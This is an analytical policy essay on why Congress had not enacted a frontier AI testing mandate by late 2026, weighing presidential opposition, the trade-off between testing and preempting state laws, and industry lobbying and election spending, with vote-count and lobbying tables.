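On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Trump responded on 14 September with six social media posts. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and compared it to the investigation of his links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he repeated the message by phone to thousands of technology executives and investors at a conference in Los Angeles, according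 to Basu. His adviser David Sacks had already described the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Trump's argument doesn't fit well with Vance's. Vance suspected that big companies wanted regulation because it would protect them, while Trump asked why they wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same bill could hardly do both to the same companies, although mild rules might protect them and harsh rules might bankrupt them.

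By the next day, Republican leaders were explaining why no vote was close. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Thune was still working on a bill with Klobuchar but was unsure it would advance. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the short calendar and other priorities. Several senators said they hadn't discussed the subject in any depth at the party's policy lunch that day. Johnson had also signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

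Leaders behave like this when they want to avoid a fight with their own president, when the calendar is full, or when they think the bill is a bad idea. None of the three leaders cited Trump's opposition in the remarks Roll Call quoted, though leaders rarely give that reason.

### The Republicans who disagreed

Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law. Hawley went further and joined Blumenthal in pressing congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the two senators wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. Even Hawley avoided attacking the administration. He told Roll Call he was glad it was doing some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up".

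Tillis was retiring, and Hawley does not face voters again until 2030, so neither had much to fear from Trump that autumn. This is consistent with the view that fear of the president was keeping other Republicans quiet. Obernolte fits the pattern less well, because House members face election every two years and he was still promoting his bill with Trahan that week. But his bill would also have blocked some state AI laws, which was something the White House wanted.

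Thune's conduct fits the theory least well. He was the best placed to act on the president's signal, and he could have dropped his bill if he had taken the posts as an order. He kept negotiating for at least a little longer, so the posts did not immediately end the Senate's effort.

### How much this explains

No mandate passed under Biden either. His administration had said it would pursue bipartisan legislation on AI, and Democrats controlled the Senate, yet S. 3312 never got a floor vote. So a testing bill can fail without a president's opposition.

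Defenders of the White House explanation can point out that Republicans held the House throughout that Congress, and that their July 2024 platform made hostility to Biden's AI order official party policy. After Trump won in November, Republican senators had a reason to abandon Schumer's year-end package and wait for a president closer to their views. This could explain the last few months of 2024, but it does little to explain 2023 or the first half of 2024, when Trump had no veto and the party had not yet written its platform.

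The administration supported some federal AI legislation. Trump backed and signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and his administration asked Congress for a law to displace state AI rules, in a December 2025 order and again in a March 2026 framework. The Republican Congress had not passed that law by early December 2026, which makes it hard to argue that members simply did what the White House wanted. Still, it is easier for a president to block a bill than to pass one, because he needs only a few leaders to do nothing rather than 60 senators to vote with him.

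It is hard to tell whether Republican leaders were following Trump or already agreed with him. Cruz had attacked Biden's approach to AI in 2024, while Trump was out of office, and might well have blocked a strict testing bill under any president. Johnson gave reasons similar to Trump's for leaving AI companies alone, but he may sincerely believe them. If most Republicans would have opposed a mandate anyway, Trump's opposition reinforced the result but did not cause it.

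The best evidence that the president had a separate effect is that Thune, who had led S. 3312 while his party was in the minority, held no vote on anything similar once he was majority leader. The president had changed by then, but so had Thune's role, and a party leader has to consider his colleagues' preferences as well as his own.

Trump's opposition was probably enough to stop a strict mandate in 2025 and 2026, but it is much less clear that one would have passed without it.

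### The midterms and the votes to override a veto

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, counting the independents who sit with them, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). Klobuchar, a chief sponsor of AI legislation, holds one of the 56 seats but is leaving the Senate because she was elected governor of Minnesota. She will appoint her own successor.

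Skinner (2026) reported in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* that Democrats had 259 of the 435 House seats on 2 December, with three races undecided. One depended on a recount due for certification on 8 December, and the other two on Louisiana runoffs on 12 December. The final total will therefore be between 259 and 262.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need if every Democrat supported it.

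| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | 259 to 262 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 60, to end a filibuster | 218 |
| Republicans needed to pass it | 4 | None |
| Votes to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed to override | 11 of 44 | 31 of 176, or 28 of 173 if Democrats win all three races |

An override would need a quarter of Senate Republicans but only about a sixth of House Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber. The seat counts are still far better for a mandate than they were in the 119th Congress. Based on the seats each party won in 2024, an override then would have needed 20 Republican senators and 75 Republican representatives.

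The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to override a veto, so absences reduce the number of votes needed. If ten Republican senators stayed away, 90 would vote, 60 votes would be enough, and only four Republicans would have to vote against the president. A senator who dislikes the veto but doesn't want a primary challenge could help override it by missing the vote.

It is hard to see who the eleven would be. From January, Republicans will hold only three Senate seats in states that Trump won by less than ten points (Kondik, 2026, *The New Shape of the Senate*). The other 41 Republicans come from states where a primary challenger is often a bigger threat than a Democrat. Tillis and Susan Collins of Maine have both broken with Trump at times, but Tillis is leaving and Collins lost her seat.

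Democratic votes aren't certain either. Democrats will hold 18 Senate seats in states Trump carried, and Kondik expects them to hold 59 House seats in districts Trump won. Supporters would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no.

Republicans have overridden Trump before, in January 2021, when Congress passed the annual defense bill over his veto. He had lost the presidential election, and most members thought the bill had to pass. Five years later, the House failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills that had gone through Congress without recorded opposition. Some members who had let those bills pass would not defy him over them. A testing mandate would have a better chance attached to a defense bill than sent to him alone.

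Voters may change some Republicans' minds. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to AI data centers helped shape key races in November. But that anger concerns electricity and land as well as dangerous models, and a Republican could respond to it without voting to require tests.

### Whether the veto will lead to lighter rules

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass modest AI rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. He argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation, but any bill must survive a president who prefers a light touch.

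The logic is sound but incomplete. A bill can become law over Trump's opposition only with the votes of eleven Republican senators and 28 to 31 House Republicans. If the most reluctant of those members want no more regulation than Trump does, Democrats gain nothing by aiming for an override and have to write a bill he will accept. If they would accept stricter rules than he would, Congress could go further than Cato hopes.

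But a veto threat produces a lighter law only if both sides prefer that law to none. Trump says AI needs no guardrail but himself, so he may demand a major concession for signing anything, such as blocking state AI laws. Democrats may prefer to wait for a new president in 2029. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee again, has opposed a light-touch approach and objects to displacing state laws if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call.

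Trump might well accept a bill that gave CAISI's existing agreements with developers a basis in law, because his administration already supports that kind of testing. Such a law would make CAISI's position more secure and perhaps bring it more money, but companies could still refuse to take part.

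## The view that tying testing to state preemption sank it

Of all AI legislation, the Trump administration has pressed Congress hardest to pass a law that would displace state AI rules, and many supporters of testing refuse to vote for it. On this view, enough members would have accepted some form of federal testing, but they disagreed about what should happen to state laws, and neither camp could reach 60 votes in the Senate without the other.

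A federal standard can be a floor, which developers must meet but states can add to, or a ceiling, which stops states from going further and may bar them from legislating on the subject at all. In the AI debate, preemption almost always means a ceiling. Negotiators can also bargain over how many state laws preemption covers and how long it lasts.

### Why anyone would trade one for the other

AI companies have a good argument for a single national rule. A developer trains a model once, sells it across the country, and can't easily make a separate version for each state. In practice the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there. States that agree on substance can still define an accident differently or set different deadlines for reporting one, and the company spends money on lawyers without making its model safer. The federal government also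 has classified knowledge about weapons that a state agency lacks.

Trump made the same case more bluntly in November 2025, when he said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

People who want testing have good reasons to keep state laws. Only states had passed binding safety rules written for frontier developers, and a state legislature can usually fix a bad law within a year or two, while Congress may not return to a subject for decades. Under preemption, if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules or didn't enforce them, nobody else could step in. State laws are also a major reason companies want a federal bill, so supporters of testing who give them up for nothing have little left to bargain with.

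Supporters of testing who would consider giving up state laws therefore want a federal system that does more than those laws. Bullock (2026) explains why a federal system might do more in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors would then compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licence of any auditor that approved everything.

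Bullock has a similar complaint about California, where Elon Musk's xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare, general account of how it handles risk. The Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for such documents. On this argument, preempting state laws could leave the public better protected, provided the federal rules were strong and preempted only the laws they replaced.

### Preemption with nothing in return

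Republicans first tried to get preemption without offering testing. On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, 215–214, with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Bullock describes the moratorium as replacing every state law aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing".

The budget bill was an attractive place for the moratorium because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority. But everything in a budget bill has to concern federal money, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. A state that wanted a grant would have to pause its AI laws.

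Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already objected to it. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. She abandoned the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on 1 July 2025, with only Tillis voting against it.

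That vote makes preemption look less popular than it was. Cruz, its main champion, voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed, and other Republicans had no reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail. The vote still suggests that Republican leaders couldn't get 50 votes for preemption alone, even with 53 seats and no filibuster to overcome.

On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. Trump and Scalise wanted it in the annual defense bill, which Congress would almost certainly pass. But that bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans still objected on behalf of their states. In early December, Scalise conceded that preemption would have to go into another bill. The House passed the defense bill without it on 10 December, 312–112. Neither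 chamber voted on the preemption language itself, so there is no vote count to compare with July's.

Trump signed an executive order the next day. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he attacked state AI laws indirectly. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. According to Jung, the order aimed to create a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

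The framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 proposed barring states from regulating the development of AI models and advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Supporters of testing wanted an agency with the power to set and enforce standards, so this advice was nearly the opposite of what they would want in exchange for preemption.

The order may also have made companies less willing to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption, since a company that expects courts to strike down state laws has less to gain from the deal. But lawsuits are slow and their outcomes uncertain, and Jung, of the technology think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

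### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan made the first serious offer to exchange preemption for evaluation. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and the model's hacking abilities alarmed many people in government.

They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. In a joint op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that a policy for such an important technology would last only if both parties wrote it.

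The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and classed those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before as large. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by CAISI, to check twice a year whether the company was following the law and whether its precautions against catastrophe were good enough. Roll Call reported that a company that refused the audit could be fined up to $1 million a day. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years to run the system.

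In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development to include testing a model before release and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. During that time, a state could not have required the kind of pre-release evaluation that many supporters of a federal mandate want.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presented preemption as raising the best state rules to a national standard. State attorneys general would have kept some power to enforce them. That fairly describes what would have happened to the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. But Roll Call reported that another document from her office also listed for preemption a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-made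 content. The federal audits would have covered catastrophic risk, which neither law is mainly about, so states would have given up more than they got back.

CAISI's authorities would also have expired three years after enactment, Roll Call reported, around the time the states got their powers back. Congress would have had to renegotiate the bargain, and the future of the audits would have been in doubt because CAISI was to license the assessors.

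### Who objected, and to what

The draft drew wide criticism. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The consumer group complained that the draft would give oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed labour unions among the critics and reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

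AI safety groups also objected, although the draft contained much of what they had asked for. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". His group had begun running advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before the draft was public. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

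Carson objects to having a federal limit on state rules at all, because he wants states free to respond to harms nobody has foreseen. Steinhauser objects at least partly to how much state authority would be given up in return for the audits, so sponsors could hope to win him over by strengthening the audits or narrowing the preemption. Carson would want them to let states go further than the federal rules.

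The sponsors had offered preemption to make audits acceptable to companies, yet NetChoice, a leading trade group for technology companies, still wanted weaker audits. It supported the effort in general but called the auditing regime "aggressive" and worried that the data-sharing duties would expose trade secrets.

Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft. He thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that its preemption was so broad that passing it as written would be worse than passing nothing. No existing preemption statute used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how many laws it covered, and courts would probably apply it to more than the three frontier safety laws.

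Bullock's remedy was one-to-one preemption, under which each federal rule would displace only state rules on the same subject. A federal audit requirement would replace a state audit requirement, for example, but leave a state law on children's chatbots in place. He predicted that if the sponsors made this clear, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral. He also wanted stronger federal powers. Under the draft, an assessor could find a company's precautions inadequate, but it wasn't clear that the company would have to improve them.

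### What H.R. 9925 changed

Obernolte and Trahan followed much of this advice. They spent seven weeks collecting comments, narrowed the preemption clause and dropped the draft's sections on schools and the workforce. The table compares the two versions, using the bill text and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for H.R. 9925.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July |
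|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers that need a licensed outside assessor | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often the assessor reports | Twice a year | At least every six months |
| State rules displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | New duties on AI developers covering frontier-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
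| How long preemption lasts | Three years | No end date |

The trade came to include less preemption and less testing. States would keep their laws on how people use AI, on children and on their own purchases of AI systems, but fewer developers would need a licensed assessor. A company below the new threshold might need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety plan, which is a weaker check than judging whether the plan is good.

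The largest companies would face stronger checks. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If the assessor recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain in writing how it would respond, according to the bill text on Trahan's website. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

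H.R. 9925 would also protect developers by making that power to suspend the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. In June, eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model from the public, with none of those protections. A company that saw this might accept testing in exchange for predictable federal rules, even if it got less preemption than it wanted.

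The revisions won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, backed the bill, according to a Trahan release on Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had called the draft net-negative, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in an earlier release on Capitol Releases, though he still saw flaws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation remained unhappy, partly because the preemption no longer expired. The group also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model unless the government stepped in. The sponsors had also removed the draft's protections for employees who report dangers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called those protections the best-designed part of the June text, though Bullock had thought them too weak.

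States could also lose their power to add audit rules well before the federal assessors started work. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors. Once the first suitable licence was issued, the largest developers would have a year to hire an assessor, and the first report could come six months after that. The outside assessments might therefore produce no reports for two years, although the yearly compliance audits would start sooner. The sponsors' summary mentions no such delay for preemption.

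The changes don't seem to have brought in new sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the six members who released the draft in June. Sponsorship is a poor measure of support, but if preemption alone had kept a large group of Democrats from supporting the bill, narrowing it that much should have attracted at least a few.

### A vote count

Preemption can block a testing law that most senators would accept in some form. Suppose, for example, that the Senate's 100 members fall into four groups.

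| Invented group | Senators | Testing alone | Testing with preemption | Preemption alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept testing only if state laws stand | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Accept testing only if federal law displaces state laws | 35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accept testing either way, but not preemption alone | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oppose any mandate, but favour preemption | 15 | No | No | Yes |
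| **Votes in favour** | **100** | **50** | **45** | **50** |

Although 85 of the 100 senators would accept a testing mandate on some terms, no version gets the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Adding state preemption to a testing bill gains 35 senators but loses 40, so the combined bill has less support than either testing or preemption alone.

The sponsors' natural next step is a partial deal that pairs testing with narrower or shorter-lived preemption. They start with the 45 senators who support the full package. The 15 who oppose any mandate won't vote for it, so the sponsors must keep all 45 and win 15 of the 40 who want state laws to stand to reach 60 votes. If narrowing the preemption drives away five of the 45, the sponsors need 20 of the 40.

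They could also start with testing alone, which has 50 votes, and add just enough preemption to attract ten of the 35 without losing any existing supporters. Either way, a partial deal that keeps the ten flexible senators needs 50 of the 75 who attach conditions about state laws. Those conditions conflict, so almost any change that gains votes in one camp loses votes in the other.

Without the filibuster, a bill would need only a simple majority in the Senate. In this example, preemption alone would then tie at 50, and a Republican vice president could break the tie in its favour. Testing alone would also tie, and the same vice president could vote it down. The 60-vote rule keeps a testing mandate from passing here, but it also protects the state laws from preemption.

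### How well the example fits Congress

Events in the 119th Congress broadly match the example. Preemption alone failed in the budget bill and never got into the defense bill. A testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, who had both voted to strike the budget bill's moratorium on state AI laws, stalled after referral to committee. H.R. 9925, which combined testing and preemption, also stalled.

But the same record would appear if most members didn't want a testing mandate. A senator who dislikes regulation can say he would support testing if it came with a national standard, and one who dislikes the AI companies can say he would support it if it came without preemption. The example assumes that 85 senators are telling the truth about their positions, which they haven't had to prove because there has been no vote on a testing bill with or without preemption.

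The strongest evidence against this view is S. 2938, which was not built around preemption but got no further than the other bills. If preemption was what blocked testing, S. 2938 should have had an easier time, at least among Democrats.

Defenders of the view reasonably answer that the pursuit of preemption can block a bill that doesn't contain it. From the summer of 2025, Republicans who wanted a national standard knew they would need Democratic votes, and federal testing was among the few things they could offer in exchange. Passing S. 2938 would have given Democrats the testing and left Republicans with less to trade. A committee chair who wanted preemption, as Cruz did, had good reason to let the bill wait. This is plausible, but that motive is hard to separate from Cruz's general dislike of strict AI rules.

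The timing also weakens this explanation. No state had a frontier safety law in force in 2023 or 2024, and California's took effect only in January 2026. Testing bills still failed in the earlier Congress, when there was much less to preempt, although preemption may have worried some members even then. H.R. 9925 also had little time, because its sponsors introduced it in late July of an election year. Bullock had noted that neither sponsor of the June draft appeared to have the backing of party leaders, and he expected opposition from both parties.

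Tying testing to preemption probably used up the best opportunity for a deal. Many of the groups that might have campaigned for federal evaluation spent June fighting the first bipartisan draft to offer it in exchange for preemption. By the time a version arrived that some of them could support, Congress was about to leave Washington. With broader support from the start, the bill might have had a committee hearing by September, when public alarm about AI suddenly rose. A hearing is a long way from a law, but it would have put the members' positions on record.

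### The price after the election

On 19 November 2026, just over two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a revision of her bill that would let stronger state laws stand. The same day, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would do the same. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release.

The SAFE AI outline would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. How much testing that involves will depend on the bill's text. Beyer said in the same release that the three were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees of jurisdiction.

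Trahan's change of position suggests that she accepted a ceiling mainly to get Republican votes. In June, Republicans held both chambers and no bill could move without them. From January, Democrats will be able to pass a bill through the House on their own, so the ceiling will be less useful there. Five months of complaints from her allies may also have persuaded her that it was too large a concession.

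Support from Maloy, a Utah Republican, is more surprising. The federal safety bill she backed leaves "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", which reflects an old conservative argument about the limits of federal power. The governors who opposed the moratorium made much the same argument in 2025. If even a few Republican senators agree, the group that accepts testing only with preemption is smaller than the party's leaders suggest.

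Democrats hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so a bill that required testing but let states set stricter rules would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, even if every Democrat supported it. It would then go to Trump, who has been asking Congress since November 2025 to bar states from doing that.

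## The view that industry money blocked it

Public Citizen and like-minded groups believe Congress did not regulate AI developers because the industry spent heavily to prevent it. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) point out in *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report, that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Polls also showed strong support for regulation, yet by early 2026 Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way. Tanglis and O'Grady think a surge of lobbyists, most of them working for corporations, has "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

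Other critics put more weight on the industry's access to the White House and on candidates' fear of its election money. The campaign-finance group Issue One complains in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen got seats on a White House AI advisory council. It also accuses the White House of sparing Zuckerberg and the head of Google's parent company from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026. Tech Oversight quotes a report that describes the industry's election money as a way to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power".

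The argument is plausible. A testing mandate would put large costs on a few companies, while each member of the public would get only a small share of the benefit, so the companies have more reason to organise. They can also stop a bill if just a few congressional leaders decline to act on it.

The companies and their lobbyists give a more benign explanation for the lobbying. Tony Samp, who has lobbied for OpenAI, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that clients "want to be in the know about what is happening in Washington." They had a lot to follow, as Nvidia wanted permission to sell advanced chips to China and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

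Anthropic also presents its political spending as support for regulation. When it gave $20 million to the advocacy group Public First in February 2026, it called for "flexible regulation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's position is harder to classify. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accuses it of lobbying Congress to obstruct regulation, but also reports that it backed the White House's voluntary testing framework of June 2026. Both could be true, because a company can want the government to test its models but oppose a law that would require it to take part.

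### Registered lobbying

Companies that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports with Congress listing their total lobbying spending, the lobbyists' names, the subjects discussed and the chambers or agencies contacted.

Meta spends more on lobbying than any other big technology company. Issue One put its 2025 total at $26.29 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google spent $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $3.4 million in the fourth (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026).

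The companies that mainly develop AI models spent much less on lobbying at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. By April 2026 it was outspending OpenAI (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), and it spent more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

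| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $7.0 million (July to December only) | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
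| Sources | Particle.news; Axios; for Google, Axios and Axios | Axios; for Nvidia, Tech Oversight | Axios; for Nvidia, Issue One |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

Published totals differ depending on what the compiler counts. Issue One gives Alphabet, Google's parent, $5.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, well above Axios' figure for Google. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4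 million. POGO probably added what outside lobbying firms reported earning, and the companies' totals may already include some of that money.

None of these figures shows how much a company spent on testing bills. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's safety, privacy and energy. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025 while it was trying to win back the Chinese market, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

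The reports are even less useful for finding out what a company wanted. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists a dozen numbered bills, on matters from chip exports to chatbots for children, and gives no position on any of them. It doesn't list S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, but it does list "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover S. 2938 and almost any other AI policy. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 covers $890,000 of lobbying, but it lists only a few broad topics, such as copyright and cybersecurity, and names no bills.

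OpenAI has one direct link to a bill that got out of committee. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an entry in a database of lobbying disclosures, lists Thune's S. 3312 among the bills that OpenAI's outside lobbyists mentioned. They may have wanted to kill it, soften it or help it pass. One of the lobbyists, Samp, had advised Heinrich, who helped lead Schumer's AI group in the Senate.

### What counting lobbyists can show

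Public Citizen's report is the most detailed attempt to measure the industry's presence in Washington. Tanglis and O'Grady searched lobbying disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. In 2022 the figure was 1,332, or 11%.

Lobbying on AI issues involved 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. A person who lobbies for ten companies counts as ten pairings. Corporations or their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the 2025 pairings. Meta had 55 lobbyists on AI issues, Google 45, Andreessen Horowitz 42 and Nvidia 28.

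Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the count may be too low, because a lobbyist who writes "energy infrastructure" may well be working on data centers. But the count is much too broad for a question about testing, because the clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which have little obvious stake in whether OpenAI must have a model tested before release. It also counts someone who mentioned AI in a single report the same as someone who lobbied on nothing else.

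It is also unclear which way the influence runs. The number of lobbyists jumped in 2023, when Congress became interested in AI, and companies tend to hire lobbyists when they think a law might pass. Tanglis and O'Grady show that corporate lobbyists greatly outnumber other lobbyists, but they don't compare members who met many lobbyists with members who met few, so their evidence can't show that lobbying held back legislation.

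### Expertise and trade associations

Companies can also influence a bill by helping congressional staff understand it. Staff drafting a testing requirement need to know what a test costs, how long it takes and what it can miss, and the developers often know best. Their help can improve a bill, but it can also leave staff with many reasons why a strict rule wouldn't work and nobody to dispute them.

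Much of this contact never appears in the disclosures. A company doesn't have to register a researcher who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for it, and testimony to a committee doesn't count as a lobbying contact.

Companies also hire people whom congressional staff already know. Anthropic (2026) listed three new lobbyists in its report for January to March. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, after about 12 years with Senator Patty Murray. Another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Former staff like these can get a meeting quickly and know which objections a chair will take seriously.

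Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying and keep their names off unpopular positions. When NetChoice criticised the audits in the June 2026 Obernolte–Trahan draft, outsiders could not tell which of its members had asked it to. NetChoice spent only $60,000 on federal lobbying that quarter, and TechNet, another technology association, spent $440,000, according to Issue One. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is far larger, had 91 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, more than any company.

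Membership in a trade association is weak evidence of a company's view on testing. Tanglis and O'Grady found that Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Data Center Coalition, but the two companies share an interest in cheap electricity whatever they think of audits.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated the 2026 midterms, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

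The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The group started with about $100 million and planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

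Public First launched a few months later to counter it and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

Reports differ on what Anthropic's money could pay for. Sledge describes the recipient as a nonprofit that Anthropic barred from spending the money on elections. Earle calls it a super PAC and reports that it gave $3 million to a committee backing a candidate. Both could be right about the money if the restriction applied to only one of the donations, or if the $3 million came from other donors.

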